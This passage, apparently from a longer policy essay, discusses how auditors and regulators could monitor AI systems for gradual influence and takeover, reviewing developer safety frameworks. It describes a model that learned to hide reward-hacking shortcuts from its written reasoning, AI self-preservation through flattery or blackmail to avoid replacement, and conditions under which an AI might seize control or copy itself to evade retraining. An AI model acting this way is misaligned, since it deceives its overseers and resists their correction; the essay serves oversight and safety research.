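Conflicts between a model's interests and those of the people it advises are rare, and successful influence makes them rarer. Auditors can stage them, but current models often recognise a test. Real conflicts avoid this problem, and auditors can look for them when developers retire models or customers consider switching, both of which happen regularly. An auditor could compare a model's advice in conversations that mention its retirement with its advice in similar conversations that don't. The model might defend itself only because it learned to from stories about AI, but that would still matter to the customer.

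### How training can hide a sign

A developer that finds a warning sign will want to train it away, but this may remove the sign without changing the behaviour behind it. Google described an example in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Part of the training penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task. In a small experimental run, this penalty also reached the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model wrote about shortcuts much less, but its solutions showed more signs of them, and it took a larger share of its shortcuts without mentioning them.

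In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and was not used for any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

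The same could happen to any of the six signs. If a developer retrained a model each time it recommended itself too warmly, the model might stop, or it might learn to do it less obviously. Suppose that, in the earlier example, hiding reduced the share of bad systems showing the sign from 90 percent to 30 percent. The sign would then be equally common in bad and harmless systems, so the auditor could not use it to distinguish them. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training and having a separate team run them and report failures without sharing the examples.

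### Conditions that could turn influence into seizure

Influence turned into rule in Bengal and Egypt when local rulers could no longer provide what the empire wanted and rivals had stopped competing. An AI might face similar changes, along with the threat of retraining, which no empire faced. These conditions are worth monitoring because they change what an AI that already had influence would gain by seizing control, though they are poor evidence of what it wants.

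| Condition | What to measure | Who could measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing intermediaries | The AI's main supporters losing office, budgets or customers | Customers' boards and regulators | Elections and ordinary business failures |
| A rival system | Customers' plans to switch, and gaps in performance between leading models | Procurement offices and independent testers | Normal competition |
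| Planned retraining or shutdown | The date, and whether the system could learn of it | The developer | Routine replacement |
| Falling need for human labour | Labour's share of income, and how long power stations and chip factories could run unstaffed | Statistical agencies and industry regulators | Offshoring, ageing populations and older machinery |

Monitors should also measure how concentrated the AI's support is, because the failure of one supporter would matter most if the AI's position depended on one minister or one hosting company.

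The presence of a rival system is the most ambiguous condition, because the rival may restrain the AI, help it, or be about to replace it, which would leave the AI with less to lose. Monitors therefore need to know how the systems are related as well as how capable they are.

Planned retraining is the condition people control best. It can make a takeover attempt more attractive, but the developer knows the date in advance and can withdraw the system's credentials and increase monitoring before the system writes anything that reveals a plan to take over. Many of these dates will pass without incident, so staff may come to treat the precautions as a formality.

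The need for human labour usually changes slowly and visibly. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice. But the national average could hide changes in the sectors that matter most for a takeover, since a country could automate its army while keeping most of its office workers. Monitors should track the need for human labour separately in armies, law enforcement and government, and most closely among the people who keep data centres running.

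### What developers and regulators watch now

European law covers manipulation most directly. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, also requires companies that follow it to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That would include attempts to influence a president's advisers, but the definition would be hard to apply to advice that makes each person slightly more dependent and does no one obvious harm.

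In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

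Manipulation then reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, including those of the EU code. The framework sets three tiers of severity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for slow influence, since a short test can't show what a model does to people over a year. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, which mostly involve people using a model against other people.

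OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes evading the controls of a developer or user, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments would qualify as extortion, but flattering users to avoid replacement probably would not meet any part of the definition. OpenAI's measure of severe harm also includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but influence that builds up over millions of conversations may never produce a distinct incident.

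These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment, watching their behaviour during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI has also begun to publish its findings. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Such a series could include a report of a model cultivating its users if someone at OpenAI were looking for that behaviour.

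Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates manipulation from loss of control. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a likely result. Google lists this under misuse by people and calls it exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such models, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. A separate level covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

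An AI that manipulated people for its own purposes would fall between the categories of misuse and loss of control. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon keeps the same division. It lists manipulation under misuse and covers loss of control in a separate section.

A research method from Google DeepMind (2026) could help close the gap by separately measuring how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. Researchers randomly assign participants to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model without that steering, or no AI at all, then compare the participants' attitudes and behaviour. Readiness is what matters for a system with its own aims, because a highly persuasive model that never manipulates anyone unprompted is dangerous mainly when people misuse it.

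Anthropic also has thresholds for harmful manipulation, but its work on misaligned systems has concentrated on more dramatic conduct. Its risk report (Anthropic, 2025) covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report left out sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. That made sense given its topic, but a model trained on approval would be most likely to gain influence through flattery. Cheng noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of its main safety goals had no goal for alignment. The company does test alignment extensively, so the omission reflects its public commitments more than its research.

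Neither OpenAI nor Google sets a threshold for how hard a model is to replace, or for how many people's positions depend on it. Developers are poorly suited to setting such thresholds, because they benefit commercially when customers can't do without a model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises Google for relying on its own judgment with limited accountability. That is a particular problem when warning signs look like commercial success, because customers and regulators have less reason than developers to overlook them.

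### Could this distract from sudden takeover?

Monitoring uses staff and computing power that developers could use to prevent a sudden takeover. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Looking for signs of slow influence would also flag many harmless systems, such as the 2,970 in the earlier example, and an analyst busy checking them may miss the one system copying itself to another server. People can often correct slow influence later, whereas a successful takeover may leave them no chance to. If AI advances as quickly as Kokotajlo expects, slow influence may never have time to matter.

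The two kinds of monitoring overlap. An AI preparing a takeover would want credentials and a way to avoid retraining, so a check on either would help against both dangers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models exert influence over social and economic life and over decisions. If they are right, monitoring only for a sudden break would miss the early stages. The two kinds of monitoring also often need different people. An insurer testing how fast it can change suppliers, or a statistical agency measuring AI's share of GDP, takes no one away from a laboratory's security team.

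Kulveit and colleagues add that most research on catastrophic AI risk has focused on deliberate misuse or abrupt action by misaligned systems. A modest shift towards studying slow influence would therefore still leave most of the effort on those two threats.

The objection is strongest inside the AI companies, where the same few specialists would have to search millions of conversations for a slight bias and also watch for a model trying to escape. If they can't do both, they should prioritise monitoring for unauthorised credentials and behaviour around retraining. Those signs are relevant to both dangers, produce fewer false alarms than popularity or dependence, and may leave only hours to respond.
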